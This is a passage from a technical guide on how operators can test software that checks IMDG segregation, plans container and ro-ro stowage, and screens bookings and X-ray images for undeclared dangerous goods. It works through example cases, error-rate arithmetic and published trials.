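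A fault in one of the small sets doesn't have to end the trial. If the tool handles paint and perfume well but confuses dry and hydrated calcium hypochlorite, the approver can exclude all calcium hypochlorite and have the booking system block it by name and UN number. The block has to work before the booking reaches the language model, because a tool that can't recognise the product can't be relied on to refer it. If the tool invents missing data, however, excluding particular cargoes won't contain the problem, and the supplier has to fix it before anyone uses the tool for bookings.

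## Testing tools that check segregation and plan stowage

A segregation checker works out how far apart the Code requires two or more dangerous goods to be. A stowage planner uses those results to choose a slot for each container. Language models scored worst on segregation and stowage in DGEval, but most of the software that does this work uses older methods, either hand-written rules or mathematical optimisation. A rule engine takes almost no time per question, so an approver can test it far more thoroughly than a language model.

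### The four levels of segregation

In the Code's class table, the number where one class's row meets another's column gives the level of segregation between them. The distances below come from *Segregating Dangerous Goods Under the IMDG Code*, a guide by The Compliance Center, a training firm.

| Number | Term | What it usually means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Away from" | At least 3 m apart |
| 2 | "Separated from" | At least 6 m apart |
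| 3 | "Separated by a complete compartment or hold from" | A whole compartment or hold between the goods |
| 4 | "Separated longitudinally by an intervening complete compartment or hold from" | A whole compartment or hold between them along the length of the ship |

The figures in metres are only a rule of thumb, because the Code defines the terms separately for each type of ship. Levels 3 and 4 are easy to confuse. The American rules for bulk solids, in eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, use the same terms. Under them, a compartment above or below can satisfy level 3 if the decks between resist fire and liquid, but vertical separation alone never satisfies level 4.

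Many cells in the table contain an X instead of a number. The X means that the table sets no general requirement and that any specific segregation requirement appears in the Dangerous Goods List. If a programmer reads X as "no segregation needed", the tool will pass some of the most dangerous combinations in the Code.

### The order of the check

A complete check has five steps:

1. Look up the two main classes in the class table.
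2. If either product has a single subsidiary hazard, look that up too and keep the stricter result.
3. Read column 16b for both entries, including their segregation groups and codes. Where it conflicts with the table, column 16b decides.
4. See whether an exception applies.
5. Turn the result into positions on the particular ship, and check each position against the product's stowage category and the ship's document of compliance, the certificate that shows which classes each hold may carry.

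The second step alone can change the answer. In the eCFR version of the table, a toxic liquid (class 6.1) must be "away from" an oxidizer (class 5.1). If the liquid is also flammable, the checker has to look up class 3 against class 5.1 as well, and the stricter "separated from" applies.

In the third step, a code that names a class also covers goods with that class as a subsidiary hazard. Some codes require the checker to use a different part of the table. Boron trifluoride dimethyl etherate, UN 2965, is in class 4.3, but one of its codes requires segregation as for class 3. According to the text of the Code at BAM, it may still travel with other class 4.3 goods if they don't react dangerously. The tool therefore has to treat this product as class 3 when checking it against goods of other classes, but as class 4.3 when checking it against other class 4.3 goods.

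The exceptions often depend on chemistry that the booking data don't contain. For example, an acid and an alkali may share a container if both are in class 8, packing group II or III, each package holds no more than 30 litres or 30 kg, and the transport document includes a set statement. They must also not react dangerously with each other, and the shipper must be able to produce a test report that proves it. A rule engine can check the packing group and package size but can't determine whether two mixtures will give off heat, so it should refuse the exception unless the statement is provided.

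### Sodium cyanide and hydrochloric acid

Sodium cyanide, UN 1689, is a solid used in gold mining. According to Shashi Kallada (2026), who runs a reference website on the IMDG Code, it is in class 6.1, packing group I, and must be kept apart from acids. Hydrochloric acid, UN 1789, is in class 8. If the two leak and mix, they produce hydrogen cyanide, which BAM's *UN 1689 Sodium cyanide, solid IMDG-Code, Amdt. 42-24 (Detailinfo)* describes as highly toxic and flammable.

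The class table requires no separation between sulphuric acid (UN 1830, class 8) and nickel cyanide (UN 1653, class 6.1). Both the American version and Shashi Kallada's *Segregation Table* (2012) show an X for class 6.1 against class 8. The requirement to separate them comes from the codes in column 16b. Shashi Kallada's *Segregation group* explains that a code beginning SGG gives the group a product belongs to, and a code beginning SG gives what it must be kept apart from. Sulphuric acid has SGG1 for acids and SG49 for "separated from" cyanides. Nickel cyanide has SGG6 for cyanides and SG35 for "separated from" acids.

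Sodium cyanide (UN 1689) and hydrochloric acid (UN 1789) follow the same pattern. Whoever writes the reference answer should still copy their codes from the operator's licensed edition, because those two entries determine the correct answer.

| Step | Sodium cyanide with hydrochloric acid | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Class table | 6.1 against 8 gives X | No separation |
| Subsidiary hazards | Neither product has one | No separation |
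| Groups and codes | A cyanide and an acid | "Separated from" |
| Exceptions | The acid and alkali exception doesn't apply, and sodium cyanide has no limited quantity relief | "Separated from" |
| Ship | Different containers, in slots that satisfy the term on that ship | Depends on the layout |

A tool that uses only the class table stops at the first row and reports that the goods are compatible. A consolidator who trusts it could put both in one container. A test made up only of class pairs would never reveal this critical error, because the tool's answer matches the table.

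Small changes to the pair expose other faults.

| Change | Right answer | Fault it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the acid first | Unchanged | The tool reads the codes of only one product |
| Replace the acid with trichlorosilane, class 4.3 | "Separated from" | The tool takes "acids" to mean class 8 |
| Use an acidic mixture under an N.O.S. name, with its group declared | "Separated from" | The tool ignores groups that the shipper declares |
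| Leave the group off that declaration | Ask, or refer the case | The tool assumes that no entry means no group |
| Replace the acid with a class 8 alkali that has no code against cyanides | No separation | The tool blocks everything in class 8 |

Trichlorosilane is a useful test case because the Code puts it in the acids group even though its main hazard is its reaction with water. Shashi Kallada's *Segregation groups* also lists strong acids under their own label, SGG1a. A program that searches for the exact text "SGG1" could find the weaker acids but miss strong ones such as hydrochloric acid.

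### How the software encodes the rules

A rule engine stores the class table, the rows of the Dangerous Goods List and the group memberships as data, and applies the steps above in code. Many of its faults are therefore in the data. If one row is missing its SG35 code, every check that relies on that row will be wrong in the same way.

Researchers have built ontologies, which are formal networks of facts and rules, from the Code. An ontology might record that sodium cyanide is a cyanide and hydrochloric acid is an acid, with a rule that any cyanide must be "separated from" any acid. A reasoning program can then work out that these two substances must be "separated from" each other, although nobody entered that pair. Adding a substance takes little work, but putting it in the wrong group will affect its results with hundreds of other substances. Thomas and colleagues describe such a system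 alongside commercial rule engines but give no error rate for either, and none appears to have been published.

Optimisers have measured results, mostly for speed and use of space. The *Literature Survey on the Container Stowage Planning Problem* (2023) cites three papers that add dangerous goods to different stages of planning: choosing which cargo to take, assigning containers to sections of the ship, and picking the exact slot. An approver needs to know at which stage a product applies segregation. If it does so only at the last stage, the earlier stages may already have put so many incompatible containers in one section that no arrangement would be lawful.

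Thomsen, Levinsen and colleagues (2026), in *RoRo stowage planning*, tested an optimiser for ro-ro ships, which carry trailers and vehicles on open decks. They worked with DFDS, a Danish shipping company. The program divides the decks into possible positions and gives each combination of a cargo unit and a slot a variable, *x*, which is 1 if the unit goes there and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose units *c* and *c′* must be kept apart, and slots *s* and *s′* are too close together. The program then obeys

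*x*(*c*, *s*) + *x*(*c′*, *s′*) ≤ 1.

The two variables can't both be 1, so the units can't occupy those two slots at the same time.

The number of such constraints grows quickly. The largest ship in the study has room for 428 trailers. With 43 dangerous units there are 903 pairs, and each pair could occupy the slots in 182,756 ways, which makes about 165 million combinations. The researchers' program starts without the segregation constraints, checks each plan it finds for breaches, and adds a constraint for each breach, so they did not have to write out every forbidden combination in advance. The method is efficient because only 5 to 10 per cent of the cargo on a typical voyage is dangerous.

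The tests used two kinds of cargo list. One had a realistic mix of classes, and the other included every class equally often, which makes planning much harder. The program had an hour for each plan, and the results are averages over three ships.

| Dangerous share of cargo | Realistic mix: dangerous cargo placed | Time | Equal mix: dangerous cargo placed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 2 minutes | 74% | 22 minutes |
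| 10% | 100% | 3 minutes | 59% | 60 minutes |
| 15% | 100% | 12 minutes | 76% | 30 minutes |
| 25% | 100% | 38 minutes | 48% | 60 minutes |

With the equal mix, up to half of the dangerous cargo stayed ashore. A tool should leave cargo ashore rather than load it unlawfully, but the planner has to be told. The test should therefore include a list of cargo that can't all be loaded lawfully and check that the tool reports what it left out.

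These results don't show that the program had the right rules, because an optimiser with a wrong rule will still produce a plan and report that it is the best one. Thomsen and colleagues give the example that class 4.1 must be 6 metres from class 6.1, but both published copies of the class table show an X for that pair. Particular substances in the two classes may need separation, so the example could have come from a specific entry, but as a general rule it is wrong. The paper also takes its rules from the 2014 edition of the Code, five amendments ago.

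### Testing every pair

The class table has 17 rows and 17 columns because it divides some classes and combines some types of explosives. That makes 153 different pairs, counting each category with itself, and a tester can check them all against the printed Code in a day or so. The tester can also find faults without a reference answer by entering each pair in both orders. For example, the tool has a fault if its answer for sodium cyanide with hydrochloric acid changes when the two are entered in reverse.

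Next, for each segregation code in column 16b, the tester needs one pair of goods that triggers it and one that narrowly fails to. The Code's 18 segregation groups need the same tests, which should include products that belong to more than one group. Nickel cyanide, for example, is in two groups, so a tool that stores only one group per product would lose the other.

A test that changes one field at a time shows whether the tool uses each field. Good candidates are those where the Code makes the answer flip:

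| Starting case | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic liquid with an oxidizer | Add class 3 as a subsidiary hazard | "Away from" becomes "separated from" |
| Class 8 acid and alkali that meet the exception | Increase one package from 30 to 31 litres | The exception no longer applies |
| The same acid and alkali | Change one packing group from II to I | The exception no longer applies |
| The same acid and alkali | Delete the statement from the transport document | The exception no longer applies |

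The tester can run a rule engine on every pair of entries in the list. The 3,000 or so entries make about 4.5 million pairs, which would take 75 minutes at an assumed rate of 1,000 a second. No expert could supply reference answers for that many pairs, but the tester can compare the results with those of a second engine.

The two engines should come from different suppliers and use different copies of the Code's data. Suppose, in another invented example, that they disagree on 900 pairs. Many of these disagreements will share a cause, such as a missing code on one entry, so the experts don't have to settle them one by one. They should find the provision that settles each cause of disagreement and correct whichever engine is wrong.

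Agreement between the engines is weaker evidence, since both may have the same mistake. Two programmers can easily misread an ambiguous provision the same way, and if both suppliers license the same data set, the comparison can't detect errors in it. The experts should therefore also check a random sample of the pairs on which the engines agree. If 3,000 of these contain no error, the error rate among agreed pairs is probably below 0.1 per cent. In 4.5 million pairs, that could still mean up to 4,500 errors, so the sample can't replace the tests of individual codes.

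The full set of tests is worth repeating whenever the data change, which can happen between amendments. IMO's *Errata and corrigenda* (2025) corrected the text of Amendment 42-24 in December 2025, a few weeks before that edition became mandatory. A test plan should name the corrections as well as the amendment. After each rerun, someone should be able to explain every answer that has changed.

### Distances on the ship

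After the tool determines that two containers must be "separated from" each other, it has to translate the term into slots. On container ships, the Code gives many distances in container spaces. Shashi Kallada's *Segregation Tool for Container ships* defines one container space as at least 6 m along the ship or 2.4 m across it. The boundary cases are therefore gaps of 5.9 and 6.0 m along the ship, and 2.3 and 2.4 m across it. Level 4 also requires containers below deck to be at least 6 m from the bulkhead between them.

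A program has to measure the separation between units from edge to edge. The trailers in the ro-ro study are 13.6 m long, so two in the same lane with their centres 15 m apart have only 1.4 m between them. A program that measured from centre to centre would record 15 m and wrongly pass them under a rule that requires 6 m.

Segregation rules also depend on the type of ship. Some rules for container ships with closed holds allow two containers in the same vertical line if a deck separates them. This exception does not apply to ships without hatch covers, and several of their horizontal rules are stricter. The tester should run a plan that relies on the exception for both types of ship and check that the tool rejects it for the ship without hatch covers. Some products also have their own separation distances. On deck, the Code requires UN 2965 to be two container spaces (at least 4.8 m) from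 flammable gases and liquids across a container ship, and 6 m across a ro-ro ship. A tool that applied the container rule to a ro-ro ship would allow them to be stowed 1.2 m too close.

Bulkheads and decks count towards segregation only if they resist fire and liquids, so the tool needs correct structural data for each ship. For at least one ship of each design in the fleet, somebody should compare the tool's layout with the drawings and its list of permitted classes with the document of compliance. A hold without the necessary certification can be the wrong place for a container even when the container's stowage category allows it below deck and nothing incompatible is nearby.

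### Late changes to a plan

Most stowage plans change after the software has produced them, for example when a booking arrives late, a container misses the ship, or a shipper corrects a declaration. With 200 dangerous goods containers on board, there are 19,900 pairs to check. Adding one container creates 200 new pairs, and a programmer may be tempted to make the software check only those.

That shortcut fails when the data change but no container moves. Suppose an acidic N.O.S. mixture is already planned close to a container of sodium cyanide, and the shipper then adds the missing segregation group to the declaration. The plan is now unlawful. The approver should test this case, and the tool should recheck the whole ship after every change of cargo, position or data, since a computer can easily run 20,000 checks.

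Finding a new plan takes longer than checking one. Thomsen and colleagues concede that their average solution times of over 15 minutes could make the method unsuitable for a terminal, where plans change constantly. A planner who can't wait will move containers by hand. The checker therefore has to work on manually edited plans, and the operator should make sure nobody can send a plan to the ship without a fresh check.

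A separate program should also check the optimiser's finished plans. The ro-ro researchers ran their 162 plans through commercial stability software, which found problems in 24 of them (15 per cent). The problems arose because the researchers' model simplified the ship's behaviour, and they say slightly tighter limits would avoid them. An optimiser that tests its own plans for segregation can miss errors in a similar way, because a rule left out of the search will also be left out of the test.

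### What class approval covers

Classification societies already formally approve ships' loading computers, and their association, IACS, publishes common requirements. Under the IACS (2020) recommendation on loading instruments, each approval applies to one ship only. The society verifies the ship's data, agrees a set of test conditions with known results, and then has the program run on board to confirm that the installed copy reproduces those results. A ship that has had a major conversion counts as a new ship.

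IACS's *Computer Software for Onboard Stability Calculations* (2017), known as UR L5, covers stability programs. The rules of the Polish Register of Shipping (2024) use nearly the same wording. A ship can be in class without such software, but the classification society must approve any it has.

The permitted error depends on how the program gets its data. Some programs use only figures stored from the ship's approved stability documents. For these, MSC.1/Circ.1229, an IMO circular on approving stability instruments, allows no error in the printed input data and almost none in the results, to allow for rounding. Programs that calculate from a hull model may differ from the approved figures within tabulated tolerances, which IACS has since revised, according to Lloyd's Register.

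Approval under UR L5 doesn't test the dangerous goods functions that suppliers may sell in the same package, because UR L5 applies to software that calculates stability. For example, a Lloyd's Register approval published by Kongsberg, a supplier of ship systems, covers three types of stability program and describes how the software deals with damage, heeling and bulk grain. A supplier could truthfully call its loading computer "class approved" even if no outside body has tested its segregation checker. The approver should ask for the certificate and read its scope. If the scope doesn't list the dangerous goods module, the operator has to test that module itself.

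The method is still a good model. The class table and Dangerous Goods List are stored in advance from an official document, so the tolerance for copying errors should be zero. The agreed test conditions could be ten or twenty complete stowage plans with known breaches, which the operator could run on every ship after installation and after each update. This would catch an old data file left on one ship, which a test at head office would miss.

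### Whether a compliant plan is a safe plan

A plan can satisfy every provision and still be dangerous, because the Code sets minimum requirements and relies on how goods are classified. The best-known case is the 2018 fire on the *Maersk Honam*. Singapore's investigators concluded that it began in the ship's third hold, which contained containers of sodium dichloroisocyanurate dihydrate, a chlorine compound for treating water. The compound travelled in class 9 as an environmental hazard, and the Code allowed it below deck. The investigators thought it might have decomposed and given off heat, but the fire had destroyed too much for them to establish the cause.

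The case shows that a perfect segregation checker would have approved the hold, although it doesn't prove that lawfully stowed cargo started the fire. The checker works from class 9 and the codes in the list, so it would not flag a large amount of one substance in a place where a crew can hardly fight a fire.

Maersk introduced its own stowage principles later in 2018, after a study with ABS. The principles divide a ship into zones according to how much risk the company will accept in each. It accepts little risk below deck and in the middle of the ship, and more on deck towards the bow and stern. Dangerous goods may no longer go next to the crew's accommodation or the main engine.

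Software can apply a company's risk-zone rules by removing slots before the search, just as it does for stowage categories. These rules need their own tests. They can add to the Code but not relax it, so the tester should look for cases where the tool accepts a slot because the company's zone allows it, although the Code doesn't. For example, the company might allow calcium hypochlorite in the bow zone, but a slot there might lack the shade from the sun that the Code requires. Zone rules can also make segregation harder, because moving dangerous goods out of the middle of the ship crowds them together at the ends. The ro-ro optimiser placed all the cargo when up to a quarter of a realistic mix was dangerous goods, but nobody appears to have published a similar test with risk zones.

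The tool should report breaches of the Code and of company rules separately. A master can sometimes accept an exception to a company rule, but not to the Code. If both produce the same red warning, people may learn to override it.

Some accidents do involve planning data. In February 2007 a stack of seven 30-foot containers collapsed in the hold of the *Annabella* in the Baltic, and the top three contained butylene, a flammable gas. Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch found failings in how stowage information passed between the shippers, planners, terminal and ship. The problem was weight and strength, so a segregation checker would not have detected it. No investigation appears to have traced a dangerous goods fire to a fault in segregation software, but this is only slightly reassuring, because investigators often can't tell which container burned first. To blame the software,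 they would also need the version, the data and the plan as it stood at departure. An operator should store all three ashore for every voyage.

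## Testing tools that look for undeclared dangerous goods

Rule engines and stowage planners can't find calcium hypochlorite that a shipper has booked as "household goods", because the booking has no UN number, class or packing group to check against the Code. Finding undeclared cargo like this takes other evidence, such as the wording of the booking, the shipper's history, the route and, in the end, the contents of the container.

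According to the National Cargo Bureau, shippers leave dangerous goods undeclared because they have a poor understanding of what counts as dangerous, find it difficult to comply with so many regulations, or deliberately break the rules. It also mentions that some carriers and ports restrict or refuse certain dangerous goods, which gives some shippers a motive to hide them. A shipper who doesn't know that pool chlorine is dangerous will probably put its trade name on the booking, and is much easier to catch than one who leaves the name off to hide it.

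### From alert to open container

Most screening tools combine several kinds of evidence. The examples in the table are invented.

| Evidence | What might raise an alert | What it tends to miss or get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | "HTH" in the cargo description | Misses vague descriptions, and flags charcoal-grey shirts in a search for charcoal |
| Trade patterns | "Cleaning powder" from a port that exports a lot of pool chlorine | Misses new routes and new factories |
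| Customer history | A shipper that used to declare pool chlorine now books only household goods | Misses the same shipper under a new company name |
| Learned model | Wording, weight and route that together resemble past cases | Misses cargo unlike anything inspectors have found before |

The tool typically turns this evidence into a score and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. A carrier employee then reviews the booking and may ask the shipper for a safety data sheet, an invoice or photographs. The employee can clear the booking, have the declaration corrected, or hold the container for inspection.

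The tool, the reviewers who check its flags and the inspectors who open the containers can each miss a dangerous shipment. Suppose the tool flags 80 per cent of undeclared goods, reviewers send 70 per cent of those for inspection, and inspectors find the goods in half of the containers they open because they look only near the doors. The whole process then finds 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 28 per cent, of undeclared goods. A supplier that quotes 80 per cent is describing only its software, so the approver should also measure the later stages.

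The test plan also has to define what counts as a case. The World Shipping Council says that containers now carry thousands of undeclared lithium batteries, according to The Maritime Executive's *High Rate of Safety Deficiencies Found in Cargo Inspection Reports*. Many such loads may be lawful under Special Provision 188, like the container of laptops described earlier. A carrier may still want to know about lawful loads, but the test should count them separately from breaches of the Code. It should also count cancelled bookings separately, because a shipper who cancels when asked for a data sheet may have been hiding something or may have found a cheaper carrier.

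### The Cargo Safety Program

In September 2025 the World Shipping Council launched the Cargo Safety Program, which gives container lines a shared screening tool and common inspection standards. The National Cargo Bureau supplies the technology. It was selected in March 2024, according to Maritime Professional's *WSC Selects NCB for Liner Shipping Cargo Safety Program* (2024). The tool searches bookings for keywords, trade patterns and other signs of risk. Carriers review the alerts and inspect containers where necessary, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Tool Launched to Detect Misdeclared and Dangerous Goods in Containers* (2025).

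Container lines often carry each other's boxes, so a careful line can end up with cargo that a less careful one accepted. The International Union of Marine Insurance's *world shipping council cargo safety program* gives this as the reason for a common approach. At launch, the program's members had more than 70 per cent of the world's container capacity, and the World Shipping Council now puts the figure at over 75 per cent. The Loadstar, a trade news site, reported that the lines would start using the tool in stages, so it may have been screening a smaller share of bookings than those figures suggest.

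The lines are competitors that cooperate under an agreement filed with the US shipping regulator, and some parts of the programme came later because they had to wait for authority under that agreement. The filings in the Federal Maritime Commission's *World Shipping Council Agreement* show that an amendment in force since September 2023 authorised the common tool, voluntary standards for screening and inspection, and databases of shippers and inspection companies that meet minimum safety standards. Authority for a shared incident database took effect only on 13 April 2026, seven months after the launch.

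BIFA (2025), the British freight forwarders' association, says that the system anonymises and pools the lines' data, and that success will depend partly on how willing the lines are to share it. The Global Shippers Forum welcomed the programme but wants to know how it works in practice and how it protects those who follow the rules.

As of October 2026, the World Shipping Council does not appear to have published how many alerts the tool has raised, how many cases inspectors have confirmed, or how many dangerous shipments it has missed. The Council's September 2026 statement on container inspections, as PortNews reports it, describes the programme but gives no results. The membership figure shows that carriers have adopted the tool, but not that the tool is accurate.

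Carriers were screening bookings long before the launch, and The Loadstar reports that the shared tool runs alongside their own systems. The shared tool builds on Hazcheck Detect, an older National Cargo Bureau product. Before the launch, the World Shipping Council's *Cargo Safety Program* page said that Hazcheck Detect was processing over 10 million bookings a month. That figure measures only how much the software read. Without counts of alerts and confirmed cases, the older system's record can't serve as evidence for the new one.

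### Why most alerts are false

Because undeclared dangerous goods are rare, even a good tool will raise mostly false alerts. Suppose a carrier screens one million bookings a year and 0.5 per cent of them contain undeclared dangerous goods. Suppose also that the tool flags 80 per cent of those bookings (its sensitivity) and 2 per cent of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
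| Undeclared dangerous goods | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Other bookings | 19,900 | 975,100 | 995,000 |
| Total | 23,900 | 976,100 | 1,000,000 |

The tool's precision, the share of its alerts that are true, is 4,000 / 23,900, or 17 per cent. About five in six alerts concern shippers who have done nothing wrong, and 1,000 dangerous shipments raise no alert.

In general, if *p* is the share of bookings with undeclared dangerous goods, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false alarm rate among other bookings, then

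precision = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Precision depends heavily on *p*, which the supplier doesn't control:

| Share of bookings with undeclared dangerous goods | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 800 | 19,980 | 4% |
| 0.5% | 4,000 | 19,900 | 17% |
| 2% | 16,000 | 19,600 | 45% |

The software is the same in every row. A supplier that reports 45 per cent precision on a high-risk trade may be telling the truth, but a carrier with safer cargo shouldn't expect the same precision. Overall accuracy is as poor a measure here as it is for a retailer's catalogue, because a program that never raised an alert would be 99.5 per cent accurate in the 0.5 per cent example.

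Nobody has a reliable value for *p*. In the National Cargo Bureau's 500 inspections, 237 containers held cargo not declared as dangerous. *Container inspections reveal misdeclared cargo, poor stowage* quotes a Bureau official who compared finding undeclared dangerous goods among them to finding "a needle in a haystack". If 0.5 per cent of such containers held dangerous goods, a random sample of 237 would have a 30 per cent chance of including none, so a sample of that size would give little information about the true rate.

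A single sensitivity figure can also hide a weakness against deliberate concealment. Suppose that 4,000 of the 5,000 dangerous bookings come from careless shippers and 1,000 from shippers who are hiding the goods. A tool that flags 95 per cent of the careless cases but only 20 per cent of the concealed ones still has an overall sensitivity of 80 per cent:

(3,800 + 200) / 5,000 = 80%.

Of the 1,000 missed shipments, 800 would then be deliberate. The test report should separate deliberate cases from the rest where the evidence allows. It should also give sensitivity by substance, since missing pool chlorine is worse than missing perfume.

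### How many alerts the staff can review

Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous shipments but gives the reviewers more work. The figures below extend the example to two other invented thresholds, with an assumed review time of ten minutes per alert.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Alerts | Precision | Missed | Review hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 0.5% | 7,475 | 33% | 2,500 | 1,250 |
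| Middle | 80% | 2% | 23,900 | 17% | 1,000 | 3,980 |
| Low | 90% | 6% | 64,200 | 7% | 500 | 10,700 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle finds 1,500 more dangerous shipments but produces about 16,400 more alerts, or 11 for each extra shipment found. Lowering it from middle to low finds another 500 but produces 81 more alerts for each one.

A carrier with two reviewers who each have 1,600 hours a year can review 19,200 alerts. At the middle threshold, 4,700 would go unread. If those were a random selection, they would include about 790 of the 4,000 true alerts, and the effective sensitivity would fall from 80 to 64 per cent. The carrier should hire another reviewer or raise the threshold until staff can review every alert. In either case, staff should start with the bookings that have the highest scores and the worst possible consequences.

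An annual total can also hide busy weeks. Two reviewers can clear roughly 400 alerts a week, so if a holiday rush brings 800, half will still be unread when the ships are due to load. The carrier must decide beforehand whether a container with an unread alert stays ashore. If it sails by default, the approver should count it as missed. Extra staff solve only part of the problem, because reviewers also become less attentive when nearly every alert is false.

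### What nobody learns from opening only flagged containers

A carrier that opens only flagged containers can measure precision but not sensitivity. Suppose it confirms all 4,000 true alerts in the example. The tool's sensitivity is 80 per cent if it missed 1,000 other dangerous shipments and 20 per cent if it missed 16,000, but the carrier's inspection records would be the same in both cases. Fires reveal some of the missed shipments, but they are too rare to show how many there were.

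A model trained on past inspection results can amplify bias in which containers were inspected. Suppose two ports each send 10,000 bookings a year, 50 of them with undeclared dangerous goods. Because of an old suspicion, inspectors open 1,000 containers from one port and 100 from the other. They will find about five cases from the suspected port and probably one or none from the other. A model that learns from the number of confirmed cases will rate the first port as about ten times as risky and direct more inspections there, which will find still more cases. If the training data also label every unopened container as harmless, the model will learn to treat shipments like those the inspectors missed as safe.

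This matters for the Cargo Safety Program because its tool looks for patterns in inspection data that carriers supply, according to Kuehne+Nagel's *WSC launches Cargo Safety Program to battle misdeclaration*. Sharing data gives the model more cases to learn from than any one line could supply. But a shipper who finds a description that gets past the shared tool may be able to use it with every member line. So carriers should keep running their own screening tools alongside the shared one, provided the two don't use the same keywords and data.

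### Opening some unflagged containers at random

The remedy is to open a random sample of containers that the tool did not flag. In the example, 1,000 of the 976,100 unflagged bookings are dangerous, or about 0.1 per cent, so opening 3,000 at random would find about three.

Three finds are enough for a rough estimate. The 95 per cent range for the number of missed shipments is about 200 to 2,850, which would put the tool's sensitivity between 58 and 95 per cent. This range is wide, but it would rule out a sensitivity of 20 per cent. If the 3,000 containers held no undeclared goods, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 1,000 missed shipments and a sensitivity of at least 80 per cent.

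A more precise estimate requires many more inspections. With 30 finds in 30,000 openings, the range for sensitivity narrows to between 74 and 86 per cent. But 30,000 is about a third of all the inspections that seven governments reported for 2025, and few carriers could do that many alone. The members of the Cargo Safety Program could share the work. Their common inspection standards would make the results comparable, and a pooled random sample would be more useful to them than another list of keywords.

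The carrier can draw part of the sample from bookings that scored just below the threshold. Suppose the 50,000 highest-scoring unflagged bookings contain half of the 1,000 missed shipments. Opening 1,500 of them would find about 15, while opening 1,500 of the remaining 926,100 would probably find one or none. To estimate the total, the analyst must multiply each group's rate by its size and add the results. Pooling the finds and applying one rate to all bookings would greatly exaggerate the number missed. The carrier should still inspect some of the low-scoring group, since well-concealed goods are likely to be there.

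Inspectors have to unload these containers far enough to identify all the cargo. The National Cargo Bureau's exercise used "tailgate inspections", in which inspectors opened the doors and looked in without removing everything. If that method reveals only half of the hidden goods, 3,000 openings will find one or two cases instead of three, and the tool will look better than it is. The shipper shouldn't know that a container has been selected, and the carrier must not replace it with one that is easier to reach.

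Before the tool goes live, the approver can also test it on old bookings. The supplier fixes the keyword list and the model using data up to a certain date, and the tester runs them on later bookings, including every case that inspectors or accidents later confirmed. This would show whether the tool recognises new shipments of known kinds. The test can't replace the random openings, because the confirmed cases leave out undeclared goods that nobody found.

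### Air cargo and security screening

Air cargo has an extra source of evidence, because security staff screen it before loading, often by X-ray. In September 2026 the International Air Transport Association (IATA) published a white paper on how far the industry can rely on that screening. Airlines and others reported 3,465 dangerous goods incidents to IATA in the first half of 2025, more than 80 per cent of which involved undeclared goods, according to Business Day.

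The 80 per cent is a share of reported incidents, not of all dangerous goods or all shipments. It also excludes incidents that nobody noticed. Geoff Leach, who managed the dangerous goods office at the UK Civil Aviation Authority, made the same point in an older Payload Asia article, *Playing with fire*. His office received about 1,000 reports a year, most of them about undeclared goods, but nobody knew how many such shipments had arrived undetected.

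IATA argues that security screening is an important layer of protection but not a primary solution, because it was designed mainly to find explosives. It is not meant to detect most other dangerous goods, such as perfume and aerosols. IATA's *Cargo Screening Alone Cannot Solve Undeclared Dangerous Goods Risk* (2026), the press release for the white paper, calls for controls throughout the supply chain. For example, manufacturers and online marketplaces would provide accurate product information, and forwarders would make better use of customer and shipment data before cargo reaches the airport.

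Some regulators see more potential in the X-ray machines. The release, which ATC News reprinted, mentions discussions among regulators about treating existing security screening as a key line of defence. A working paper at ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, suggests that its security and dangerous goods panels work together to find ways to identify undeclared lithium batteries. IATA's *2026 discussion paper on security implications with power banks in hold baggage* acknowledges that screeners are expected to recognise the most dangerous goods in an image because they are trained and certified. IATA represents airlines, which would bear some of the cost of more alarms at the airport, so it has an interest in having dangerous goods caught before they get there.

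In 2014, the UK Civil Aviation Authority had a prototype for detecting lithium batteries tested on cargo. McLachlan (2014), in *Detection of Lithium Cells and Batteries Through X-Ray Screening*, explains that automation had made undeclared batteries harder to find, because fewer people were looking at the images and the automatic systems did not detect lithium batteries. The manufacturer Rapiscan made the prototype by adapting the software of an existing cargo scanner. It detected more than 70 per cent of bulk lithium-metal batteries of the common C and D sizes, with a false alarm rate below 10 per cent. It detected 40 to 60 per cent of single batteries.

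These results may overstate how well the software detects batteries. The researchers couldn't put batteries inside real shipments, so they attached them to the outside of loaded pallets. A dishonest shipper would put them in the middle, where dense cargo could hide them from the software. The false alarm rate is also uncertain, because it came from images of ordinary cargo at Gatwick, Heathrow and Hong Kong, and the researchers had no manifests to show which shipments contained batteries. They recommended collecting manifests in future work. The Authority nevertheless considered the results good enough to propose an international performance standard.

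*Detection of lithium batteries using security screening equipment*, a 2024 report that Rapiscan led for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), describes a live trial with 748 bags from passengers' hold baggage. The software raised lithium alarms on 21 per cent of them, or about 157 bags. Screeners saw suspected prohibited batteries in ten bags, so at most about 6 per cent of the lithium alarms led to such a finding. Many of the other alarms were for batteries that passengers may lawfully pack. Counting rejections for any reason, the machine rejected 32 per cent of bags during the trial, compared with 11 per cent in normal operation.

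The trial also had the problem of opening only what the machine flags. The report estimates that 1.34 per cent of bags contained prohibited batteries, or ten suspected bags out of 748. Screeners didn't normally view the images of bags that the machine had cleared, so they could have missed batteries in those. One screener did notice a suspicious battery among tools in a cluttered bag that had raised no lithium alarm. But the ten suspected cases came from images, and the researchers did not open all of those bags to verify them. The true share could therefore be higher or lower.

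X-rays and booking data could still work well together. Suppose an air carrier handles one million shipments, 0.5 per cent of which contain undeclared bulk lithium batteries. Its booking tool performs as in the earlier example, and its X-ray software detects 70 per cent of these shipments with a 10 per cent false alarm rate. Suppose also that the two tools' errors are independent.

| What triggers an inspection | Found | False alarms | Missed | Precision |
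|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking tool | 4,000 | 19,900 | 1,000 | 17% |
| X-ray | 3,500 | 99,500 | 1,500 | 3% |
| Either one | 4,700 | 117,410 | 300 | 4% |
| Both together | 2,800 | 1,990 | 2,200 | 58% |

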